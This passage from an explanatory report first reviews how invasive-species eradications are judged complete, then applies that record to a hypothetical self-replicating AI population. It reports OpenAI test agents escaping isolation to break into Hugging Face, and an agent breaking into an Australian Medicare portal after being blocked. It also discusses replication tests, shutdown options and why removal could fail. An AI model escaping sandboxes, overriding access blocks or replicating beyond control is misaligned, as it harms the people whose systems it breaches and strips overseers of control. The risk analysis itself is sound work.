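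Analysts from Landcare Research, a New Zealand institute, mapped the places that the sentinels had not covered and asked for new searches of 31 to 48 percent of each zone. The hunters found this counter-intuitive because most of the gaps were probably poor pig habitat. They searched the gaps anyway and also checked good habitat where they thought a pig might hide. Neither search found a pig. Other people on the island reported six possible signs of pigs, but none turned out to be real.

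Macdonald and Walker say the island was certified pig-free 22 months after hunting began. That would be January 2007, when the crew removed the last sentinel, but the plan also included two aerial surveys that spring. On the much larger Kangaroo Island in South Australia, officials declared feral pigs eradicated in June 2026. ConservationBytes' *World’s largest successful island-wide eradication of invasive pigs* (2026) dates the "likely" eradication there to just over two years earlier and says the declaration had to wait for a separate proof phase.

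### When cleared zones add up to an uncertain whole

Campaigns over very large areas usually clear one zone at a time and then move their crews to the next. If managers declare each of ten zones clear at a 95 percent probability of absence, and the errors are independent, the probability that all ten are clear is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. It would be closer to 95 percent if the errors shared one cause, such as a habitat that crews always skip.

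Continued surveillance of the cleared zones can raise the figure, even if it is cheap and not very sensitive. Survivors multiply, so each year without a report is stronger evidence than the last. In the table below, a zone that still has survivors starts with one occupied patch, and the number of patches doubles every year. The public has a 10 percent chance per year of noticing each patch.

| Years without a report | Chance that survivors in a zone would have gone unnoticed | Probability that one zone is clear | Probability that all ten are clear |
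|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 95.0% | 60% |
| 1 | 90% | 95.5% | 63% |
| 3 | 48% | 97.5% | 78% |
| 5 | 4% | 99.8% | 98% |

If the survivors did not multiply, five years without a report would raise the probability for all ten zones only to 74 percent. The method therefore works best for a fast-breeding species that people notice. It also requires managers to keep enough money and staff in reserve to return to any zone where someone finds a survivor.

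Ramsey and colleagues cite the campaign against nutria on the Delmarva Peninsula, on the US east coast, as an example of this two-stage approach. Nutria are large South American rodents, the same species as Britain's coypus, and they destroy marshes by eating plant roots. From 2002, trappers and dogs removed about 14,000 of them. The last known animal was caught in 2015, but officials did not declare eradication until 2022. The seven-year wait was much longer than the two-year rule requires, but the marshes were extensive and hard to search.

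### Pricing a false declaration

A threshold of 95 or 99 percent is easy to explain, but the choice between them is arbitrary. Regan, McCarthy and colleagues (2006), in *Optimal eradication*, proposed stopping when the total expected cost is lowest. That total is the cost of the searches plus the cost of a false declaration multiplied by its probability. In practice, managers should search for another year as long as

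(fall in the risk of a false declaration) × (cost of a false declaration) > cost of another year's search.

Regan and colleagues applied the rule to bitterweed, which Queensland had tried to eradicate, and found that the programme had been cautious about when to stop.

Rout, Kirkwood and colleagues (2014), in *When to declare successful eradication of an invasive predator*, studied the removal of foxes from Phillip Island in south-eastern Australia. The island covers about 100 square kilometres and is connected to the mainland by a bridge. Foxes had helped reduce its little penguins from ten colonies to one. From records of hunting, trapping and baiting, the researchers estimated that 11 foxes (range about 5 to 20) were left in June 2012. They then asked how long managers should continue if nobody found another fox.

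Fox control cost 160,000 Australian dollars a year. The researchers assumed that a false declaration would mean repeating six years of work, at a cost of 960,000 dollars. Another year of control is therefore worth the cost only if it lowers the risk of a false declaration by more than about 17 percentage points. They found it best to declare success after three clear years, when the probability of eradication was only 69 percent. That probability is far below the usual thresholds, and it is somewhat overstated because the model counts the island as clear even if one fox remains.

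Waiting until the seventh year instead of stopping after three would raise the probability to just over 90 percent, at an extra cost of 640,000 dollars. That would be worthwhile only if a false declaration cost more than about 3 million dollars. If a false declaration cost 16 million dollars, or 100 times as much as a year of fox control, waiting up to nine years could be best.

The result therefore depends mostly on the cost of a false declaration, which is also the hardest number to estimate. The baseline of $960,000 leaves out both the harm that returning foxes would do to the penguins and the income from almost 500,000 visitors a year who pay to watch the birds come ashore. Ramsey and colleagues note that managers often worry most about losses like these and their own reputation, and so try mainly to avoid declaring too early.

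The probability of survival is uncertain too. Regan's rule requires estimates of how easily searchers detect the species and how long it persists. Rout, Salomon and McCarthy (2009) replaced these estimates with the pattern of past sightings in *Using sighting records to declare eradication of an invasive species*. Rout, Thompson and McCarthy (2009) pointed out in *Robust decisions for declaring eradication of invasive species* that neither version allowed for uncertainty in its estimates.

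### Foxes in Tasmania

The formula for the probability of absence assumes that every reported find is genuine. In Tasmania, people disagreed about whether foxes had ever established a population. Around 2001, reports spread that someone had smuggled fox cubs onto the island, which had no foxes. Police could not confirm the reports. The state government started an eradication programme that relied heavily on poison baits and is usually said to have cost about 50 million Australian dollars.

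The physical evidence consisted of a few carcasses, the last of them in 2006, and fox DNA in about 60 of some 10,000 animal droppings that crews collected. Researchers working with the programme concluded that foxes were widespread. Critics replied that people could have planted the carcasses as a hoax and that the DNA test could give false positives. A false-positive rate of about six per thousand would account for all the positive droppings, but the results could also be real, because a sparse fox population would leave few droppings.

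In 2015 Peter Caley, David Ramsey and Simon Barry tried to determine from the carcasses alone whether the foxes had survived, reasoning that drivers should have kept hitting foxes if they were widespread. They concluded that the foxes had most likely died out by 2013 or survived only as a small, weak population, which disagreed with the interpretation of the droppings. No positive dropping has been collected since 2011.

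Few people now argue that Tasmania has a large fox population, so the dispute over whether foxes were present matters mainly for judging the programme. It may have achieved one of the most valuable eradications on record, or it may have spent its money baiting an island without foxes. Years without finding a fox can't settle the question, because we would expect to find none in either case. The government still had reason to act on weak evidence, since foxes would have threatened native mammals that had already disappeared from the Australian mainland.

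### Oriental fruit flies in California

A programme can also meet the official criteria for eradication many times without getting rid of a pest. The oriental fruit fly, an Asian species that attacks hundreds of fruits and vegetables, has turned up in California repeatedly since 1960. Zhao, Hui and colleagues (2019), in *The failure of success*, counted 564 announcements that the US Department of Agriculture had eradicated it. Officials had declared success in 25 different years in one city, and in 8 to 19 different years in each of 12 others.

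Zhao and colleagues argue that the official criteria for declaring flies eradicated are too easy to meet, so small populations survive the treatment and reappear later. Officials usually end a campaign after about three fly generations without a catch, which can take only months. The researchers divided the state into cells of 100 square kilometres and found that the flies returned most often to the cells where they had first appeared, and that the intervals between detections were getting shorter. Even if the criteria had ensured 95 percent confidence that the flies were gone, about 28 of the 564 declarations would have been wrong.

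Other entomologists, including Donald McInnis, think that most of these outbreaks are new arrivals. Travellers frequently bring infested fruit into California. The lure used in traps strongly attracts male oriental fruit flies, and in warm weather a female can lay more than a thousand eggs. A surviving population should therefore grow quickly enough for traps to catch many flies within a year or so. Some genetic studies have found a mix of lineages among flies caught in the state, as one would expect from repeated introductions.

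The pattern of recurrence fits both explanations. Places that receive the most infested fruit, such as Los Angeles, would have the first outbreaks and also the most. Growing travel and trade could shorten the intervals between outbreaks. Comparing the DNA of flies from successive outbreaks in the same neighbourhood would provide better evidence.

Whether the flies survived treatment or arrived later affects where agencies should spend money. If they survived, officials should treat larger areas for longer. If they are new arrivals, longer treatment would achieve little, and better border inspection and more traps would help more. Both could be true in different places. In either case, a declaration of eradication in California has usually meant that one outbreak is over, and residents can expect another.

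### The screwworm barrier

*The large‐scale removal of mammalian invasive alien species in Northern Europe* distinguishes eradication, where there is no immediate prospect of recolonisation, from complete removal that needs continuing effort to maintain. Britain's coypus were eradicated in this sense. The second category includes grey squirrels on the Welsh island of Anglesey and mink in the Scottish Highlands, where animals can return from neighbouring land. Managers may need buffer zones, fences or regular control to keep such areas clear.

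The New World screwworm is the largest example of the second kind. This fly lays its eggs in the wounds of living mammals, and the larvae eat the surrounding flesh, which can kill a cow. Females usually mate only once, so a female that mates with a sterile male leaves no offspring. Starting in the 1950s, the United States released huge numbers of sterile flies from aircraft, and by 1966 it had eliminated its resident population. But flies kept coming back from Mexico, and in 1972 there were about 95,000 cases.

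The United States therefore worked with its neighbours to push the fly south. They cleared Mexico by 1991 and Central America over the following 15 years or so, then held a line at the Darién, the forested region between Panama and Colombia. That line was much shorter than the US-Mexico border, so it was far cheaper to defend. A plant in Panama produced sterile flies for weekly release along the barrier, at a cost of about 15 million dollars a year. The US Department of Agriculture estimated the savings to American livestock producers at about 900 million dollars a year.

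A small reinvasion can be eliminated. In 2016 screwworms turned up in the Florida Keys, where they killed about 135 endangered Key deer. Officials released some 188 million sterile flies, and the outbreak was over by the following spring.

The barrier in Panama then failed. The country had recorded about 25 cases a year, but in 2023 it recorded more than 6,500. The movement of infested cattle, much of it illegal, probably carried the fly north faster than it could have flown. The fly reached southern Mexico in November 2024. In September 2025, Mexican officials confirmed a case in Nuevo León, less than 70 miles (113 kilometres) from Texas. By then the United States had closed its border to Mexican cattle.

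Rebuilding the barrier of sterile screwworm flies is much harder than maintaining it. At the height of the earlier campaign, a plant in southern Mexico produced about 500 million sterile flies a week, but it closed in the early 2010s, after Mexico had been free of the screwworm for about two decades. In 2025 the plant in Panama could produce only about 100 million a week. The United States announced a new plant in Texas with a planned capacity of 300 million a week, but it would take time to build. In two years the screwworm had already recolonised most of the territory that the earlier campaign had taken decades to clear.

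## What is known about AI systems copying themselves and being shut down

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training. Anyone who can read the file can copy it, but a copy does nothing until it runs on suitable computers, and the largest models need several specialised chips that each cost tens of thousands of dollars. By autumn 2026 nobody had publicly confirmed a population of AI systems that kept itself running and multiplied outside its developer's control. The available evidence comes from tests of the separate skills this would take, from incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) got past their restrictions, and from older self-spreading software.

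### What a self-sustaining population would need

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, described the steps rogue replication would require in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (Clymer, Wijk and Barnes, 2024). First, someone steals the model's weights, the developer publishes them, or the model copies them out itself. The copies then earn or steal money, use it to obtain computers, and start more copies on them. They also have to hide well enough to survive attempts to shut them down.

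Developers publish the weights of many models, so for those the first step has already happened. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) put the best freely available models four to eight months behind the best private ones.

A population of AI copies grows only if the copies earn more than they cost to run. If one copy needs eight chips that each rent for 2 dollars an hour, running it for a year costs about 140,000 dollars. If it earns 100,000 dollars in that year, the population shrinks as the money runs out. If it earns 280,000, it can pay for a second copy within the year. Running copies on stolen computers avoids the rent, but only until the owners notice.

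Clymer and colleagues found no decisive barrier to AI agents multiplying on a large scale. They estimated that agents would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they took 5 percent of the income from a common email fraud, in which criminals pose as colleagues or suppliers to redirect payments. They also thought that authorities would struggle to shut down agents spread over many hidden groups of computers. These are estimates of what very capable agents might do, and the income estimate assumes that agents could take that share from human criminals, who can also use AI. In 2025 METR still treated rogue replication as one of three main threats when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5. It judged that model unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk in this way, but developers have since released much stronger models.

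### Tests of the separate skills

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested AI models on parts of self-replication since 2023. Its tests cover obtaining a model's weights and computers to run it on, starting a copy and keeping it running. On a set of 11 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time.

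A model that averages 60 percent across the stages of replication can have a much lower chance of completing them all. If it had a 60 percent chance at each of four stages, and the results were independent, it would complete all four about 13 percent of the time. The models actually did better at the early stages, such as obtaining computers and money, than at starting copies and maintaining them. The tests were simplified, and many used simulated banks and cloud providers. The UK AI Security Institute argues that a model that fails the component tasks probably can't replicate, but does not claim that a model that passes them all can. It considered the models of 2025 unlikely to succeed in real conditions and had no evidence that any had tried to replicate without being prompted.

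Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, reported that two freely available models made working copies of themselves in laboratory trials, one in five out of ten trials and the other in nine out of ten. The researchers had told the models to copy themselves and had given them access to a computer, so the trials did not test most of what a population needs to sustain itself.

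### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them as agents in isolated environments, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The agents got past the isolation and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for answers to their test tasks. They ran code on dozens of its servers.

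The dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and its shorter summary, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training use a security flaw to reach the internet, and an internal team notices around this time |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to a test run, which they allow to continue |
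| 5 July | After an outage, staff discover that agents have taken over an internal software server |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face makes the attack public |
| 19 July | An alert about activity in OpenAI's own systems starts a new investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |

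OpenAI identified its agents nine days after the break-in began and 55 days after agents had first exploited the flaw. The alert on 19 July concerned what agents were doing inside OpenAI's network. Two days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The companies made the connection when they found that they were investigating the same stolen credentials.

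According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company, which was the victim, noticed the intrusion sooner, detecting it that same week with the help of AI that sorts security alerts. The company could tell that an autonomous system was responsible but not which model. Its staff then had trouble analysing the attack because commercial AI models refused to process the logs, so they ran a freely available model on the company's own machines.

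Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier alerts as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The account of these alerts comes from OpenAI itself. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, wrote an independent 91-page analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. The automated review that OpenAI uses in its public products was not running during the tests. OpenAI has since run it on some of the recorded activity and reports that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

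Stopping the agents took longer than identifying them. OpenAI began ending the test runs as soon as it investigated the alert of 19 July. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down everything running on that family of models and locked away the weights. On 29 July they found another version still in use and shut it down too. Searching its own systems was much easier for OpenAI than searching strangers' computers would have been.

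The agents had gained access to other companies' servers, but they were not a self-sustaining population. The models directing them ran on OpenAI's computers, at OpenAI's expense, and OpenAI could stop the agents by ending the runs.

### The Medicare portal

The second incident was smaller but took much longer to come to light. On 18 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent was researching Australian medical spending. When a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some information, the agent broke in and retrieved non-public files.

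Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened after the breach. The agent broke in on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI recorded the incident internally by 12 August, 54 days later, after reviewing what it called billions of past training and test runs. It emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an address for public tip-offs, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the email nine days after OpenAI sent it.

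The size of the review may explain much of the delay before August, but not the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email. Government systems had not detected the breach either, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the files contained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The agent was working on a research task that OpenAI had set, so it was not a self-sustaining population.

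Two cases are too few to establish a typical detection time, and they exclude any that were never detected. In both, OpenAI could afterwards search its records of what its agents had done. It would have no such records of a stolen copy running elsewhere.

### Options for shutting down a widespread AI

The most detailed public assessment of emergency measures is *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by RAND, an American research organisation. It examines three measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice if an AI threatened a catastrophe and had spread, or would soon spread, around the world.

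Nuclear explosions high above the Earth produce electromagnetic pulses that can destroy electronics. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States with strong pulses. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold, so data centres might survive while the electricity grid failed. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

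One way to shut down the internet would be to disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its root servers, and nine of them are headquartered in the United States. Most lookups would fail after about a day, but an AI could store the numerical addresses and do without names. The government could also try to stop the largest networks from exchanging routing information, but it would need control of nearly all of them at once, and most are probably based abroad. Crews could disconnect the physical links, though there are more than 1,000 exchange points and some 600 undersea cables, active or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and the main groups of cables would disrupt most traffic without stopping it.

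All these ways of shutting down the internet would at best contain the AI. People would still have to remove the copies and organise that work without the internet.

Vermeer's remaining option is to use other AI. One kind of program would copy itself widely to use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs, and another would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. He considers these tools more promising than the other measures but highly speculative. A program restricted enough to stay under human control might be too weak to defeat the rogue AI, although its operators could run it on whole data centres while the rogue AI would have only stolen machines.

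Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has spread globally, and that governments should focus on prevention and on planning a joint response. He does not assess local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, which he thinks would probably be better when the targets are known, so his conclusion does not cover a few copies at known sites.

Officials would also have to work out who or what was behind an attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise asked participants to advise the US president during a simulated global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and identifying the attacker emerged as a key need. In July, Hugging Face could not tell which model had attacked it.

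### Takedowns of worms and botnets

The closest existing record is of malicious software that spreads by itself or through infected emails. Its operators often link the infected computers into a botnet, a network they control remotely. Unlike a large AI model, a botnet runs on ordinary computers and generally depends on its operators for new instructions.

| Malware | Infected computers before | Action taken | Afterwards |
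|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | About 9 to 15 million in January 2009 | Defenders blocked its contact with its operators from early 2009 | Nearly 1 million infected six years later |
| Emotet | More than 1.6 million between April 2020 and January 2021 | Police seized its servers in January 2021 and deleted it from infected computers in April | Returned in November 2021, with about 130,000 infected by March 2022 |
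| Qakbot | More than 700,000 in August 2023 | The FBI took over the network and sent out a program that removed it | New infected emails by December 2023 |

These counts are rough. Researchers often count internet addresses, but several computers can share one address, and a computer's address can change. The Emotet figures are also running totals for a period.

Conficker was a worm that spread between Windows computers through a flaw Microsoft had patched a month before it appeared. Every day it generated a list of website names and checked them for instructions. A coalition of companies and researchers registered or blocked those names before the worm's operators could use them. The operators responded with a version that generated 50,000 names a day, and the coalition arranged for registries in more than 100 countries to block them.

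This cut the operators off but left the worm on the computers. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, found nearly a million machines still infected after six years, though the attackers had long abandoned them. The number had fallen by roughly a third a year from the estimates of early 2009. National centres set up to help people clean their computers had no visible effect. The infection disappeared more slowly than people replaced computers running Windows XP. Some internet providers may have seen little reason to act against a worm that no longer did anything.

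Officers from eight countries took over the Emotet botnet's servers and sent infected computers an update that deleted the software on 25 April 2021. Less than seven months later, its operators began rebuilding it through computers that another botnet, TrickBot, had already infected. The new Emotet had about 8 percent as many infected computers as before. The clean-up may have removed nearly every copy, but people who still had the code could start again.

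People have also used one self-spreading program to remove another. In August 2003, a week after the Blaster worm began infecting Windows computers, someone released a worm called Welchia, which entered through the same flaw, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Welchia generated so much traffic that it disrupted networks, including the US Navy and Marine Corps intranet, and administrators had to remove it as well.

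## Applying the eradication record to a spreading AI population

Few malware takedowns have aimed to remove every copy of a program, so they provide little evidence for estimating the odds of eliminating a spreading AI population. The record on pests and weeds covers thousands of attempts at complete removal, but it applies to AI only where copies of a program behave like rats, moths or weeds.

### Earlier comparisons

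The comparison is several years old. The World Economic Forum's *AI weeds* (2018) described a scenario in which simple algorithms multiply like weeds until they choke the internet. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) likened dangerous AI agents to an invasive species, whereas other accounts focus on a single system in one laboratory. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people control which AI systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection comes from an open environment. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry objects that the programs now evolving without human direction do so in sandboxes (isolated test environments). That is a fair description of those experiments, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face also started in isolated environments and got out.

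Other writers have borrowed methods of control. Hossaini's *Modelling the Threat from AI* (2025) recommends using containment frameworks from epidemiology for self-reproducing machines. Stone and Stone's *Python Hunting* looks to Florida's laws against Burmese pythons, many of which were probably abandoned by their owners, for ways to regulate abandoned robots and other objects that AI controls.

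*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) makes the most detailed use of ecology, adapting a standard model of population growth to AI agents. Nobody appears to have applied the success rates of past eradication campaigns to AI. The comparisons below are therefore inferences unless a named work makes them, and there is no known AI population to test them on.

### Matching the terms

The closest equivalent of infested area is the number of running copies, but crews would have to search machines. Crawley and Tanaka count only active systems that can help to add more, which excludes stored files and idle machines. One copy may also occupy several machines. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic ran a relatively large model, slowly, on 15 cheap Android TV boxes working together, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*. A thousand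 such copies would occupy 15,000 boxes. The gross area to search would be every device that might hold part of a copy, which could be millions. The recent Kimwolf botnet included more than 1.8 million Android devices.

Delimitation would mean listing all the copies. Officials in Auckland could draw a circle around each hornet find because a queen's flight range is limited. A copy can start on any machine it can reach through the network, so searchers would have to follow stolen passwords, payments and network traffic, much as investigators trace firewood. Copies that work together have to exchange messages, which could lead searchers from one to the next, as collared pigs led hunters to others on Santa Cruz Island, but this method would not find a copy that works alone.

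Stored weights resemble a seed bank, but they do not decay, and deleting running copies does not deplete them. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes a worm that could carry its weights with it or download them again from a public site. Removing the file from that site would stop only the worms that rely on downloading it.

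Unlike a seed, a stored copy of an AI model cannot start by itself. A person or another program has to run it, so it is more like a source of reinvasion. Emotet's operators restarted their botnet in this way after police had cleared it. If a laboratory lost control of another model, that model would be a new arrival, even if every earlier copy were gone.

The FAO's definition of eradication includes resting stages, so a model with public weights could not be eradicated in that sense, because anyone may have kept the file. At most, a campaign could stop every copy running outside human control and keep watching for new ones, as the United States had to keep watching for the screwworm after eliminating it. A stolen private model might exist in only a few stored files, but nobody could be sure of having found them all. The UK AI Security Institute gives a similar reason for early detection,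 warning that the risks of autonomous replication may be especially difficult to reverse.

An isolated data centre is the closest equivalent to an island. One operator controls every machine and can cut the power, so no landowner can refuse access and every copy can be shut down at once. The comparison weakens if copies can leave the data centre or the operator's records are incomplete. OpenAI, for example, missed one version of its models when it first shut them down after the Hugging Face attack.

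### Whether one surviving copy is enough

Crawley and Tanaka first consider copies that work alone. In each interval, a copy tries to add others and succeeds with probability *q*. A success adds *κ* copies on average, and a fraction *μ* of all copies is lost, for instance when their computing budget runs out or someone shuts them down. A population of any size grows if *κq* is greater than *μ*. A single survivor could then restart it, though so small a population might still die out by chance.

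If the copies collaborate, a larger group is more likely to succeed. Crawley and Tanaka assume that the chance of success for *N* copies is

*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*₀)(*N*/*N*₀)^(−*β*),

where *p*₀ is the chance measured for a group of *N*₀ copies, and *β* is the gain from collaboration. The population now has an Allee threshold, below which it shrinks:

*N*_crit = *N*₀ · ((1 − *p*₀)/(1 − *μ*/*κ*))^(1/*β*).

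In their illustration, 16 copies have a 10 percent chance of success but would need 20 percent to replace their losses. With *β* at 0.035, the threshold is about 463 copies. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would see the population decline and might wrongly conclude that any number was safe. Crawley and Tanaka therefore propose that laboratories increase the number of agents gradually, under controlled conditions, and measure how their abilities change.

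The same formula suggests a way to eliminate a remnant. If defenders raised the loss rate from 0.20*κ* to 0.25*κ*, the threshold would rise from 463 to about 2,900 copies. Agencies do something similar when they disrupt moths' mating. But the threshold is also sensitive to the other inputs. If the gain from collaboration were twice as large, the threshold would fall from 463 to about 86.

Relying on this threshold would be unwise. Its inputs are illustrative, and Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI's published data on teams of agents in cybersecurity tasks covers teams of at most 16. They also expect the threshold to fall as individual models improve. They assume that every copy is equally likely to be lost, but the copies that survive a takedown would probably be the best hidden. Until somebody measures how success depends on group size, it is safer to assume that one surviving copy is enough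 for the population to recover.

### Two scaling results and two answers

The chance of eliminating a large AI population depends heavily on which result from the eradication record applies. In the insect campaigns, each tenfold increase in area divided the odds of success by 1.3. The formula for independent escapes gives a far steeper decline. The table below applies the insect ratio to numbers of copies, assuming a 90 percent chance of success at 100 copies. The last column assumes each copy has a one in 10,000 chance of escaping.

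| Copies | Chance of success, insect ratio | Chance of success, independent escapes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 87% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 84% | 37% |
| 100,000 | 80% | 0.005% |
| 1,000,000 | 76% | Practically nil |

The escape formula is probably more accurate for copies on hacked devices with many different owners. The insect ratio comes largely from campaigns that used sprays, sterile males and traps, which can clear a district without anyone finding each insect. Nobody has a proven equivalent for AI copies on hacked devices. The ratio is also based on campaigns that officials chose because they looked feasible, and it relates success to area, not to the number of insects.

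Real escapes would not be independent, though, because copies share hosts. If a cloud company finds the copies on its servers, it can remove them all together, and if it overlooks them, they all survive. The chance of complete removal therefore depends more on how many separate operators have to act than on how many copies there are. Suppose that a million copies run at 20 cloud companies, and that each company has a 1 percent chance of leaving some behind. The chance of complete removal is about 82 percent. If the same million copies were spread over 1,000 companies, it would be about 0.004 percent.

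An escape rate of one in 10,000 is also optimistic, judging by Conficker, which was still on nearly one million computers after six years. A campaign to clean every machine should do better than that, but if one copy in 100 escaped, the chance of eliminating 100 copies in one round would be only 37 percent.

Repeated rounds help only if they come quickly. If one copy in 100 escaped each round, a campaign against 1,000 copies would leave about ten. An immediate second round would have a 90 percent chance of removing all of them, if they were no harder to find. But if the ten doubled every day and the next round took a week to organise, there would be 1,280 of them, more than at the start. Survivors of insect and weed campaigns usually take months to recover, which leaves time for another round and partly explains why the recorded odds of eradication fall so gradually.

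### How long the window might be

The time available to eliminate a growing population can be estimated as

window = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ number at detection) − response delay.

The threshold is the number of copies beyond which complete removal is no longer realistic. The response delay runs from detection to the start of effective removal. Every input is an assumption. If the population is detected at 100 copies and the threshold is 10,000, the threshold is 6.6 doublings away. Two delays from 2026 give some idea of how long a response might take. Seven days passed between Hugging Face's public disclosure of the attack and OpenAI's report that it had shut its models down, and 29 days passed between OpenAI's internal record of the Medicare breach and its email to the agency.

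| Doubling time | Time from 100 to 10,000 copies | Left after a 7-day delay | Left after a 29-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 7 days | None | None |
| 3 days | 20 days | 13 days | None |
| 7 days | 47 days | 40 days | 18 days |
| 30 days | 199 days | 192 days | 170 days |

The doubling time matters most because it multiplies everything except the delay. The threshold and the number at detection have much weaker effects. Detecting the population at 10 copies instead of 100 adds 3.3 doublings, or about three days at the fastest rate in the table and 100 days at the slowest. The response delay matters little if copies double monthly but uses up the whole window if they double daily.

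The chance of success falls gradually as the number of copies grows, and the threshold depends on the share of copies that escape. Under the escape formula, the chance of success is 37 percent when the number of copies equals one divided by the escape rate, so a threshold of 10,000 corresponds to an escape rate of one in 10,000. If one copy in 100 escaped, the threshold would be 100, and in this example the population would already have passed it by the time anyone noticed.

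The best available estimate of the doubling time is vague. Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic expect an AI that spreads through cheap household devices to have "a doubling time of days". No such system exists yet. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that parts of the replication process could take days on weak hardware, so the population would grow more slowly than some conventional malware. A model that broke into data centres might double much faster, but Anthropic's experiments did not demonstrate this.

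Defenders might be able to lengthen the doubling time, which would help more than finding the population slightly earlier. In Crawley and Tanaka's equation for copies that work alone, the population grows by *κq* − *μ* per interval, which is additions minus losses. If copies add 30 percent to their number each day and lose 20 percent, the population doubles in about seven days. If defenders raised the daily losses to 25 percent, it would double in about 14 days, and the time from 100 to 10,000 copies would rise from 46 to 92 days. If losses reached 30 percent, growth would stop. A small improvement in security lengthens the doubling time more when additions and losses are already close to balance.

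Exponential growth also makes delay more harmful. A weed whose edge advances at a constant speed, and which took one year to cover 100 square metres, needs nine more years to cover 10,000. An AI population that has doubled steadily from one copy to 100 needs only as long again to reach 10,000, so if it is found at 100 copies, half the time has already passed. Past eradication campaigns showed only a weak link between reaction time and success, but this is little reassurance here because many of those invaders spread too slowly for a few months to make much difference.

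### Reasons for a shorter window

An AI population might hide deliberately and improve its methods while people were trying to remove it. Pigs and goats learn to avoid hunters, but each animal learns mostly for itself. Digital systems could share a successful escape method across the whole population at once, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species*, which reports on the paper by Müller and colleagues. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary says that evolving AI could pass on acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for random mutations. *The Next Ecology*, a forum post, suggests that an escaped model could also test changes on its own copies and see which did better.

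The evidence for such adaptability is still limited to small steps. In Zhou and Freeman's tests, a model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) got AI software running on eight of nine types of hardware. Conventional malware can't adapt to unfamiliar devices in this way. But models with 30 billion parameters or fewer made mistakes when they had to combine the steps of replication. GLM-5.2, a larger public model, completed all the steps, but only in a simplified test. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match it by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate.

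There may also be nobody who can switch the copies off. In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from new technology, describes an AI that rents computers from a provider that doesn't know what it is running. The provider could still end the service once somebody told it. If the copies ran on hacked household devices, thousands of owners would each have to act, and many would not know that anything was wrong.

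A participant in the online discussion *Personality self-replicators* expects such systems to replicate quickly and fill any suitable niche almost at once. That would leave little time to act while the population was small. Once the niche was full, further delay would not make the task larger, as with long-established rats on an island, but those rats can be killed with poison bait and there is no equivalent for AI.

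### Reasons for a longer window

Large models are hard to move unnoticed. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, cybersecurity experts said that sending hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic. One thought that the most powerful models could not currently replicate because they need so much computing power. This is a good argument against the rapid spread of the largest models, but a weaker one against the spread of a model with 9 billion parameters, which takes up about 9 gigabytes at one byte per parameter.

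The biggest advantage over pest control is that people own and run the AI's whole habitat. Large models need specialised chips, and the chips' owners can keep logs, charge customers and cut off access. Gulf News points out that computing depends on a few large providers. In 2024 a faulty update from one cybersecurity firm disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals around the world. A deliberate fix could presumably spread as widely, whereas no agency can make every forest uninhabitable to a beetle overnight.

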